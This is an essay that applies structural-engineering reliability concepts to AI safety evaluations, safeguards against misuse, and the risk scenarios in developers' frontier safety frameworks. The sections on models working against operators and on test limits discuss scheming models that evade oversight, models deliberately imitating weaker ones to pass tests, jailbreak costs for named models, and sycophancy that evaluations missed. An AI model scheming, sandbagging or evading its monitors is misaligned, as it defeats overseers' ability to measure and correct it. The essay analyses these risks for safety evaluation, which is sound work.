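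*Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes*, by Markova, Sousa and colleagues, calculated beta for parts designed under the rules of 20 countries, each of which may adjust the Eurocodes' recommended values. For a typical mix of loads, beta ranged from 2.9, for a steel-and-concrete floor slab in a Latvian theatre or church, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in a British sports facility. Parts under the most common types of floor load generally met the target. A whole building is normally more reliable than any one of its parts, so the low values don't mean the buildings are unsafe. Still, masonry walls already had by far the highest betas in 1980, so decades of calibration have not made safety uniform.

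### Gross errors and unknown ways of failing

All these betas describe ordinary variation, such as somewhat weaker steel than usual or a snowier winter. They leave out gross errors, such as forgetting the reinforcement in a beam or misreading a drawing. Nadolski and colleagues point out that the target values in the codes do not account for human error either.

This is a large omission. According to *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems* (Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues, 2025), well-designed, well-built and well-maintained structures typically fail because of an abnormal load, a gross error or an unexpected failure mode. They do not typically fail because a high ordinary load coincides with a low strength, which is what beta measures.

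Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, found that buildings collapse less often on average than the calculations suggest, although one might expect the opposite. Leaving out earthquakes and floods, the median failure probability in the literature they gathered was about 1 in 94,000 per year. The observed rate of collapse worldwide was about 1 in 300,000 per year.

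The comparison is loose. A calculated failure concerns one part and one limit state, while a collapse brings down all or much of a building. The calculated values also ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion, and the sample of publications was not representative. The calculations omit most human mistakes, which makes the values too low, and ignore reserves of strength, which makes them too high, so the two errors may offset each other.

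Where mistakes are common, the reserves may not be enough. Proske and Schmid note that collapse rates are high in various developing countries, a pattern often attributed to human error and lack of training. If that explanation is right, they write, the safety concept behind modern codes applies only to a limited extent in those countries.

In *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety*, Ditlevsen (1983) argued against code writers adding an allowance for gross errors to the failure probability. He thought engineers should describe safety with two numbers, one for the theoretical failure probability and one for how prone the structure is to failure through gross error.

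It makes sense to treat unexpectedly heavy loads and design mistakes separately because they have different remedies. A larger safety factor reliably protects a beam against snow that is 30% heavier than expected. It does little for a beam whose designer misplaced a decimal point, but a second engineer who checks the calculation may catch that mistake.

Beck and colleagues have a simple model of how inspection reduces this kind of risk. Several parallel bars share a load, and an accident occasionally destroys one of them. Nobody notices until the next inspection, and before then the load may exceed what the remaining bars can carry. The risk from this undetected damage is proportional to the time between inspections, so inspecting twice as often halves it.

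### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Some engineers concluded early on that the safety factor was obsolete. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argued that no single value of the factor has any engineering significance and that the probability of failure should replace it. The two roofs support this view, since both have a safety factor of 2 but their chances of failure differ nearly 300-fold.

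Hansson, a philosopher of technology, thinks that safety factors do a job that probabilities can't. According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, they compensate for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than expected
2. materials worse than expected
3. errors in the theory of how the structure fails
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human error, for example in design

Only the first two are kinds of variation, which statistics can describe. The other three are errors in the theory or in how it is applied, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

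Hansson illustrates the point with a ship that a shipbuilder has convincingly shown to be unsinkable. According to an economic analysis, lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save, and the ship should therefore sail without them. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, in case the analysis is wrong and the ship sinks.

Even for the first two sources, the probabilities can be unreliable. Failures happen at the far ends of the curves, where there are few data, and several curves may fit the available measurements equally well. For example, the beam with the erratic load (VQ = 0.40) and a ratio of 4.4 has a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure if strength and load are lognormal, but about a 1 in 1.7 million chance if they are normal with the same averages and scatter.

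Code writers can work back from a code's reliability level to the cost of failure it implies. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* points out that this implied cost can differ by several orders of magnitude between two codes that are about equally justifiable.

In the later paper *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) call the two approaches complementary. Probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure would help, but safety factors remain essential for dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to.

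The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), whose model code supplies standard curves for loads and strengths, defends the use of probabilities, but its *Annex D* accepts much of the criticism. *Annex D* says that the results cannot be read as frequencies of actual failures, because the data are too scarce, and that they do not include gross errors. It also concedes that determining which type of curve is right would take unrealistic amounts of data, so the committee standardises the choice.

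JCSS treats the probabilities as the degrees of belief of a group of experts, which engineers should update when measurements arrive. Judgement is inevitable with or without probabilities, but the probabilistic method at least makes it explicit. JCSS concludes that going back to fixed rules because data are lacking "is no realistic alternative".

This reply is persuasive for ordinary loads and strengths. An engineer who picks a factor of 2 by feel has also made an assumption about scatter, but one that nobody else can inspect or correct. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) treats such rules as methods for reaching decisions, not as criteria for which decision is right. Such a rule can work well for decades, but it gives no guidance on when to change it.

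The reply is weaker for unknown ways of failing. Experts can state a degree of belief that "something else" will go wrong, but they have little to base it on and no measurements to update it with. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes that the approach should in principle handle all uncertainties, yet present practice still includes separate measures for robustness and quality assurance.

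Hansson's position has a difficulty too. Code writers calculate modern partial factors from the variation in loads and strengths. They make some allowance for inaccurate formulas, but no explicit allowance for unknown failure modes or human error. Any margin against these problems entered the factors unnoticed, through calibration against older buildings that had survived some of the same problems as well as their loads.

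Later refinements can remove that reserve, also without anyone noticing. Under the new American rules, Galambos again arrived at the 50-pound-per-foot beam, which has a fifth less steel than the 62-pound beam from the older method. Judged by beta, the extra steel was waste, but some of it may have protected the floor against mistakes that beta leaves out.

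## What would count as load and resistance in an AI evaluation?

Engineers can calculate a beam's reliability because they agree on which quantity is the load and which is the resistance, and they measure both in the same unit. AI evaluators first have to decide what counts as each. They could treat the model, with its refusals and filters, as the resistance and attackers' efforts to get past them as the load. Or they could treat the model as part of the load, because it adds to what an attacker can already do. The resistance would then be whatever protects a power grid or keeps a pathogen out of reach. Each choice gives a different limit state and calls for different tests.

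### Attackers against safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out the version in which the safeguarded model is the structure. Their attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and both load and resistance are amounts of time. In simplified form, the load is T, the time an attacker will spend before giving up. The resistance is W, the time the attack would take if the model answered every request, plus E, the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards. The limit state is

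T = W + E

The safeguards begin to fail when the time an attacker is willing to spend equals the total time needed for the work and the evasion.

Suppose an attack needs 300 answers and a model without safeguards supplies ten a day, so that W is 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 90. Of ten people who try in a year, perhaps four would persist for 30 days and only one for 90, in which case the safeguards stop three of the four. (The full model is more gradual: extra time raises the chance of success instead of guaranteeing it.)

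To estimate E, the developer pays a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and records how long the team takes to get answers to a list of harmful requests. Constant account bans would disrupt the exercise, so the testers keep their accounts and the developer adds the time a real attacker would have lost to each ban.

This mapping is useful for arguing that a model's safeguards hold. Developers need that argument once tests have confirmed that the model can give meaningful help because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, they can then no longer argue that it can't. The mapping is of little use for open-weight models, since users can bring E close to zero by removing the safeguards.

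*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured this kind of resistance in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models, then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that defeats the safeguards for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

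| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below about $14,000 |

The low figures are more reliable, because a successful $58 attack proves that an attacker needs no more than $58. The $14,000 figure applies only to the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and it assumes an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's adjustments produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even if the $14,000 figure is right, it is less than half of what the novice in the safety case might have, so a developer would still need to know how many novices would spend that much.

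Unlike snow, which falls on whatever roof is beneath it, an attacker who can't break one model can try another. If all four models could help equally with an attack, the resistance that matters to the public would be that of the weakest, $58. Attackers can also share what they find. Clymer and colleagues model each attempt as independent, but a published jailbreak can lower E for everyone at once, so they simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still had work to do after the safeguards failed. A developer that could restrict access within one month would act in time, but not if the attack took only days.

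### A model that adds to the load

The second mapping sets the safeguards aside. Write A for what an actor can do alone, Aₘ for what the same actor can do with the model's help, and D for the difficulties and defences that remain in the world, such as scarce materials, hands-on laboratory skill and well-maintained software. The limit state is

Aₘ = D

The harm comes within reach when the actor's ability with the model, Aₘ, is just enough to overcome the obstacles, D. Uplift is the difference between Aₘ and the actor's ability without the model, A. In the CSIS guide's ladder-and-gate analogy, D is the height of the gate and uplift is the rungs the model adds.

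This mapping applies to the argument that the model is not capable enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls this an inability argument and defines it as a claim that the system cannot do something "even absent any safeguards". Evaluators should therefore test a helpful-only version of the model, so that the developer doesn't count the same refusal twice, once as inability and once as a safeguard.

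To find a severe case, a designer looks for the heaviest load, while an evaluator using the template looks for the easiest attacks that could still do serious damage, where D is lowest. If the model can't enable even those, harder attacks should be less of a concern.

The second limit state is harder to quantify because its load and resistance have no common unit. The template ranks attackers in tiers, so a evaluation might test, for example, whether the model lets a technical non-expert work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. But nobody has measured a power grid's defences on that scale. The template uses a qualitative threshold of acceptable risk, on the grounds that a numerical one would suggest more rigour than evaluators can deliver.

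Keeping D separate from E also shows what different protective measures do. If a water company uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software, an attack on the company becomes less likely to succeed, but no safeguard becomes harder to evade. Clymer and colleagues account for such measures in separate terms of their calculation, either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. These measures help against every model, including open-weight ones.

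### What a test result proves

Suppose the owner of the shelf from the first section loads it with 100 kilograms of sandbags and it holds. Engineers call this a proof load. It shows that the shelf can hold at least 100 kilograms, though its true strength may be 101 kilograms or 200. If the result misleads anyone, they will underestimate the shelf's strength, so the error is on the safe side.

Standing for years has a similar effect. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) calculates that a structure that has survived its first five years is more reliable over the rest of its life than it seemed when new, partly because survival makes low values of its strength less likely. But learning that the fifth year brought an unusually heavy load slightly lowers the estimate, probably because such a load is also evidence that the site gets heavy loads.

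In the second mapping, the evaluator tests something on the load side. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. If it fails, the test shows only how far it got, and someone with better tools or more patience may get further with it. A failed test is like a winter with little snow, which doesn't limit how much may fall on the roof the next year. The error here is on the unsafe side, because the test makes the model look less capable than it is.

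| Test result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A shelf holds 100 kg | Its strength is at least 100 kg |
| A model completes a task | Its ability is at least that high |
| A model fails a task | Its ability has no proven upper limit |
| Testers defeat safeguards for $58 | Their resistance is at most $58 |
| Testers find no way through for $14,000 | Their resistance is at least $14,000 against the attacks tried |

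The last row comes closest to a proof load, but a better attack may still succeed with less effort. That is why the safety case by Clymer and colleagues requires red-team members to be more competent, on average, than the novices they represent.

More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries addressed this problem in the research priorities from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. They treat the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model can do, so most evaluations underestimate worst-case risk. (They call this bias "conservative", a word engineers use for overestimating risk.) In their example, from April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users. They conclude that established methods cannot estimate a model's worst-case risks with high confidence.

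In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a version of this mathematically. The proof concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but does not guarantee success. For example, a person who sees red and green can sort cards as a colour-blind person would, but a colour-blind person cannot sort them correctly by colour. Similarly, a model can hide its ability to tell inputs apart but cannot fake that ability. No test of behaviour can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

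Clean results still have some value, which Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If an evaluator is unsure whether a model gives harmful output for 1% or 0.5% of test prompts, 520 prompts with no harmful output shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. If they are 1 in 100,000 and half that, the result provides almost no evidence for either. Nobody knows how rare the most severe harms are under test, but Kaur shows that even 100,000 prompts with no harmful output could not halve the odds of the higher rate if it were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

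Making a test better at separating dangerous models from safe ones helps more than making it larger. Suppose a procedure would get harmful help from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If it is tried once and gets no harmful help, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. But the evaluator would have to know both percentages, and could learn the 90% figure only from models already known to be dangerous. The figure would be lower for a dangerous model that deliberately held back.

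Developers who can't establish an upper limit on ability have a reason to fall back on the first mapping. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that restricting access is a rational hedge when a developer doesn't know what others will get out of its model. It adds that the developer's own tests can't be enough, and that independent evaluators need the resources to look for what the developer missed.

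### When the model works against its operators

Both mappings so far involve a human attacker, but the attacker could also be a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them, which researchers call scheming. The first mapping counted the model's training to refuse as part of the resistance, but that training can't be counted as resistance when the model is the attacker. In the second mapping, Aₘ becomes the ability of the model alone, and D consists largely of the developer's oversight, which the model may be able to weaken.

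Structural engineering has a mild form of this problem. A beam carries its own weight, so making it thicker adds both strength and load. Engineers can handle this because they can calculate the weight from the drawings. But the short formula for the reliability index assumes that load and strength vary independently. If every increase in load came with a corresponding loss of strength, the two scatters for the previous section's beam, which had a 1 in 550 chance of failure, would add directly to 0.33 instead of 0.239. Beta would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the chance of failure would rise to about 1 in 56. A model that became better at evading oversight as it became more capable would have this kind of dependence.

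Google DeepMind has published a safety case for such a threat, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and in tests it did not show enough of either. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the argument. They found it unusually explicit for a public justification of a model release, but did not think it could support a high-stakes deployment decision.

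One of their objections is that DeepMind may have put the limit state in the wrong place. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Access to a critical system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause both accidents without any stealth, so a model might need much less skill than the safety case assumes. The safety case also did not describe the oversight in enough detail for the reviewers to judge how much it could withstand.

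The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. Even a sound conclusion might not last, because developers want their products to have some of these abilities, such as awareness of their situation.

Evaluators can separate load from structure again by treating the whole model as load and counting as resistance only what the model cannot influence. This is close to what *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls a control argument, that the system can't do something "given existing safeguards". Limits on the model's access to critical systems and monitoring by independent software would both count as resistance. The model's written reasoning would count for less. Mahran's analysis suggests that a model can use a record it controls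 to hide only what the other records also miss, if evaluators compare them. The template also describes a trustworthiness argument, that a model will behave well even if it is capable of harm. That argument has no counterpart in either mapping because it claims that there is no load.

### Whether safety engineering is the right model

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to using safety engineering as the main model for AI. In his view, aircraft and reactor engineers mostly manage complexity. They make sure that an enormous number of parts, which they can understand and test, rarely fail together. An AI system has a fairly simple layout, but its central part is hard to understand, and the danger comes from adversaries, who may be people or the AI itself. Researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to adversaries, but he considers that work experimental.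 He doesn't think information security is a much better model, because it too mostly involves managing complexity. He later conceded that some safety cases might not need to treat the AI as an adversary.

Others in the same discussion found the comparison useful because AI does so badly in it. One participant guessed that developers could make a case that brought the risk of disaster from very powerful black-box models down to between 1% and 5%, and called that level horrifying. The American snow maps are based on a target failure rate of about 3 in 100,000 a year for an ordinary building.

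Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, defend established safety methods on different grounds. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case but left out most of the work that gives it value. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one check on them. For weapons-related knowledge, a developer would start by examining the training data, then train the model to refuse, add further protections in case it fails to refuse, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The work would continue until the developer retired the model.

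Feakins and colleagues concede part of Shlegeris's point, though they do not answer him directly. They acknowledge that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields with significant differences, and they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as uncertain as frontier AI.

Barrett and colleagues used an established assurance method to review DeepMind's safety case, in which the model is the adversary. The method helped them find a doubtful assumption about stealth and gaps in the description of oversight. They had less success weighing the evidence formally. The exercise forced them to examine the tests from several angles, but they did not report numerical scores because the probabilities they would have had to assign were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

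Developers can therefore write down a limit state and question each term in it, as engineers do, even when the load comes from an adversary. They have much less reason to adopt the engineers' numbers. A factor of 1.6 on snow relies on weather records, and snowfall, unlike an adversary's choice of attack, does not depend on where the weaknesses are. For T = W + E, the developer would have to base E on the easiest attack a determined person could find, because an average over all attacks would include many that no competent attacker would choose.

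## Which worst-case scenarios do AI developers and regulators use now?

Both limit states in the previous section depend on who is attacking. A novice with $30,000 and a team with millions of dollars will get different amounts of help from the same model, so the choice of attacker can decide whether the model passes. Structural engineers take their load cases from a standard, but AI developers mostly write their own scenarios, even where regulators require them to have some.

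### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to fulfil them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Every company that signs must consider four risks:

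- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for further risks, for example to public mental health or to the environment.

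The four entries name types of risk but not their severity, like a building code that lists snow and wind without giving the loads a building must withstand. The next step, Measure 2.2, doesn't add those numbers. It is a single sentence that tells signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk. Signatories decide how many to write and in how much detail, and the measure doesn't specify the attacker, the time available or the number of people who might be hurt. For cyberattacks, one company could test whether a lone beginner can disrupt a chain of hospitals, and another whether a criminal group can black out a region.

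The choice of scenario affects later steps. Evaluators must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. Choosing a weak attacker lowers this requirement, though probably not by much, because the code separately requires state-of-the-art elicitation. A company may also go without independent testers for a new model that is no more capable than one it has already assessed, as long as it foresees no materially different scenario.

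The rules describe a fixed attacker for one danger, the theft of unreleased models. The outsiders companies must guard against include a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to a million euros on the operation. The group has its own major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

This is very close to a reference scenario, so regulators can evidently write one. Theft is an easier case, though, because a thief either gets the weights or doesn't, and the security industry has long experience with this kind of intruder, whereas nobody has a record of epidemics started with the help of AI.

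Outsiders will not usually see the scenarios that companies write under the code. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Their evaluations must be reproducible, but a company can show this by giving its data and code to the AI Office in confidence.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI specify

Some developers' policies specify part of what the European code leaves open. The table compares the thief in the European code with thresholds from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI calls its lower threshold High and its upper one Critical.

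| Threshold | Who is assumed | Money, time and equipment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not specified | Potentially catastrophic, no figure |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with support from recent PhDs from leading programmes | Millions of dollars, no time limit | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
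| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | A novice with a basic relevant background | Not specified | Terror attacks with known agents |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or the model without human help | Laboratory equipment, if the model works alone | Possibly millions of deaths |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Not specified | Not specified | Existing kinds of attack on a larger scale |
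| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | The model with tools, without human help or with only a general goal | Not specified | Possible catastrophe through military or industrial systems |
| European Commission, theft of a model | About ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to €1 million | Loss of an unreleased model |

The two companies describe their novices similarly, but neither says how much time the novice has. One evaluator could give chemistry graduates an afternoon with a chatbot, another could give laboratory technicians three months and a workbench, and both could report that they had tested novices. OpenAI's "expert" is also vague, since the word could mean a recent PhD or one of the few hundred leading specialists Anthropic refers to when it asks whether a model could replace one.

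Both companies measure a model's help against a fixed year. OpenAI compares its novice with someone who has the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the help it gives counts as uplift against OpenAI's baseline but not against Anthropic's. If evaluators instead compared each model with the one before it, every release might add too little to cross the threshold, even if the total increase were large.

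OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

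For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two of the three tiers in the second document repeat High and Critical from the first almost word for word, even though the stated size of the harm is lower by a factor of hundreds, at least in dollars. OpenAI may reason that anyone who can make such a weapon could kill fifty people or thousands. But when engineers move a building to a higher risk category, they also increase the loads it must bear.

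### How a danger gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Evaluators can measure the ability with tests that closely track the potential for harm.
3. The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
4. The harm is "net new", which means that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
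5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* for these criteria. According to METR, Meta's policy also covers elicitation and when to halt development.

Under the fourth criterion, even a known weapon counts as a new danger if a model puts it within reach of people who could not have made it before. The second criterion is more troubling because it makes the list of dangers depend on which tests exist. The Eurocode, by contrast, keeps a load without usable records on the list and gives it a nominal value. OpenAI puts dangers that it can't yet measure rigorously in a separate group of research categories, which may prompt extra precautions but have no High or Critical thresholds. In 2025 this group included nuclear and radiological weapons.

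OpenAI's second framework covers all four risks in the European code, but its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and has no worked-out tiers. The company thinks monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before release. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which take time and leave traces, but it means OpenAI has no settled manipulation scenario that a model must pass before release.

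Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the developer adds protections. For weapons of mass destruction, it considers actors with low to medium resources, which could mean anyone from OpenAI's novice to a small funded group. The April 2026 version added a category of tracked capability levels. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed this addition but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

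Outsiders could not repeat the tests using only the published policies. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and it publishes its own arguments with sensitive parts removed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient. By contrast, a structural engineer doesn't have to defend the list of load cases for each new building, because that was done when the standard was written.

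OpenAI decides in advance which test scores count as a warning that a model may have reached a threshold. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment", based on the scores, expert opinion and other evidence. An outsider with only the scores might therefore reach a different conclusion.

### Equally able models with different verdicts

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and the rating called for stronger safeguards.

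A model that is good enough at hacking falls in the top category of OpenAI's main framework, but that skill alone would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. The policy's four thresholds concern non-novel chemical or biological weapons, novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic may still address the danger from hacking outside the policy, which it limits to the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

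Two companies that watch for the same danger may set different thresholds for it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A doubling of the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's, if automation plausibly explains much of it and further acceleration seems likely. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months, so that an advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take four.

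Now suppose that each company has a model that triples the pace, and that Anthropic's other conditions hold. The 20-week advance takes about seven weeks. Anthropic has clearly crossed its threshold, while OpenAI is well short of the fivefold speed-up. (OpenAI could still reach Critical by its alternative test, a research agent that outperforms human scientists.)

A model would reach Anthropic's threshold before OpenAI's Critical threshold, but OpenAI's response is more drastic. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans stronger security, closer monitoring and outside review, but has committed to delaying development only under certain conditions, such as a clear lead over its competitors.

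### Independent scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, scored every company on every criterion and recorded supporting quotations and reasons for each score.

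Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. Unrealistic criteria therefore can't fully explain the low scores, because competitors were already doing much of what each company left out.

The criteria resemble a building code. A company should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection, so that if a test score reaches one level, the safeguards must reach another. Finally, it should model the risk to show that these safeguards keep it below the stated limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

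The percentages are a poor guide to how safe each company is. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A precise but badly chosen scenario could earn more credit than a well-chosen but vaguely described one. The scoring also involved judgement, and the scheme came from earlier work by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors.

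Several of the policies have changed since, so the 2025 scores no longer describe the rules in force at these companies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind updated its framework in April. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

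Revisions do not always make the rules stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Stelling and colleagues had already found that commitments at some companies weakened over time without a clear justification. When a company revises a threshold just as its models reach it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has learned something or relaxed its standards.

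### Whether developers should choose

Developers have good reasons to want some freedom to change their tests. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because such tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. By contrast, the chairs who led the drafting of the European code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. A detailed test updated on that schedule would be out of date most of the time.

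Different kinds of models, such as chat assistants and agents that run their own tools, also lend themselves to different attacks. A developer is usually the first to know what a new model can do.

These points support flexible tests more than flexible scenarios. A scenario involving a biology graduate with six months and $50,000 can stay the same after a new model comes out, even if evaluators need a new way to measure how much the model helps. American engineers likewise kept snow on their list of loads when they redrew the snow maps in 2022. But scenarios can also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to better fit the danger it had in mind, and in July it revised its threshold for automated research, which it admits has been difficult to define.

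The need for secrecy is another reason to let developers choose the scenario. A precise public scenario for a biological attack might give someone ideas, and a developer that knows the exact tasks could train a model to look harmless on them. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing the attacker and the size of the harm while keeping the tasks confidential. For nuclear weapons, a government is better placed to write the scenario because, as OpenAI acknowledges, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

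The main argument against leaving the choice to developers is that they have incentives to choose easy or vague scenarios. A company that writes a demanding scenario may have to delay a model that a rival could release under an easier one. The law can add to the incentive to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be harder to prove in court that a developer broke a promise to test for "novices" than a promise to test for biology graduates with six months and $50,000.

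Anthropic accepts part of this case. It warns that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Third parties could start doing this without an agreed list of scenarios, but they would then have to judge, for each model, whether the developer had picked a severe enough attacker. A developer who disagreed could reasonably ask what standard they were using.

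## How should a reference scenario be selected?

A developer criticised for testing against too weak an attacker can fairly ask how strong the attacker should have been. Regulators of nuclear plants and chemical sites, and government emergency planners, have long had to answer similar questions about disasters that nobody would stage as a test.

### A broken pipe and one more failure

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it can melt if it loses its cooling water. American operators must show by calculation that the plant would survive a design basis accident, a severe accident that regulators specify in advance.

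eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, from the online edition of American federal regulations, sets out one accepted way to do the calculation. The analyst considers a range of pipe breaks, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The analyst also assumes "the most damaging single failure" of the emergency cooling equipment. The reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, and the radioactive material left in the fuel gives off 1.2 times as much heat as the standard figure. These multipliers do much the same job as the partial safety factors in a building code.

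The plant then passes or fails based on whether it meets a set of limits, regardless of how likely the pipe is to break. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* requires the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), with no more than 17% of their thickness oxidised. It also sets limits on hydrogen, the shape of the core and long-term cooling.

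Analysts must calculate enough breaks of different sizes and locations to be sure of including the most severe, rather than assume that the biggest is the worst. They also try at least three values for how freely the water escapes. If the results suggest that the fuel would get hottest below the lowest of these values, they must try lower ones until they find the peak. An AI evaluator could likewise search for the worst scenario instead of choosing the one that sounds worst.

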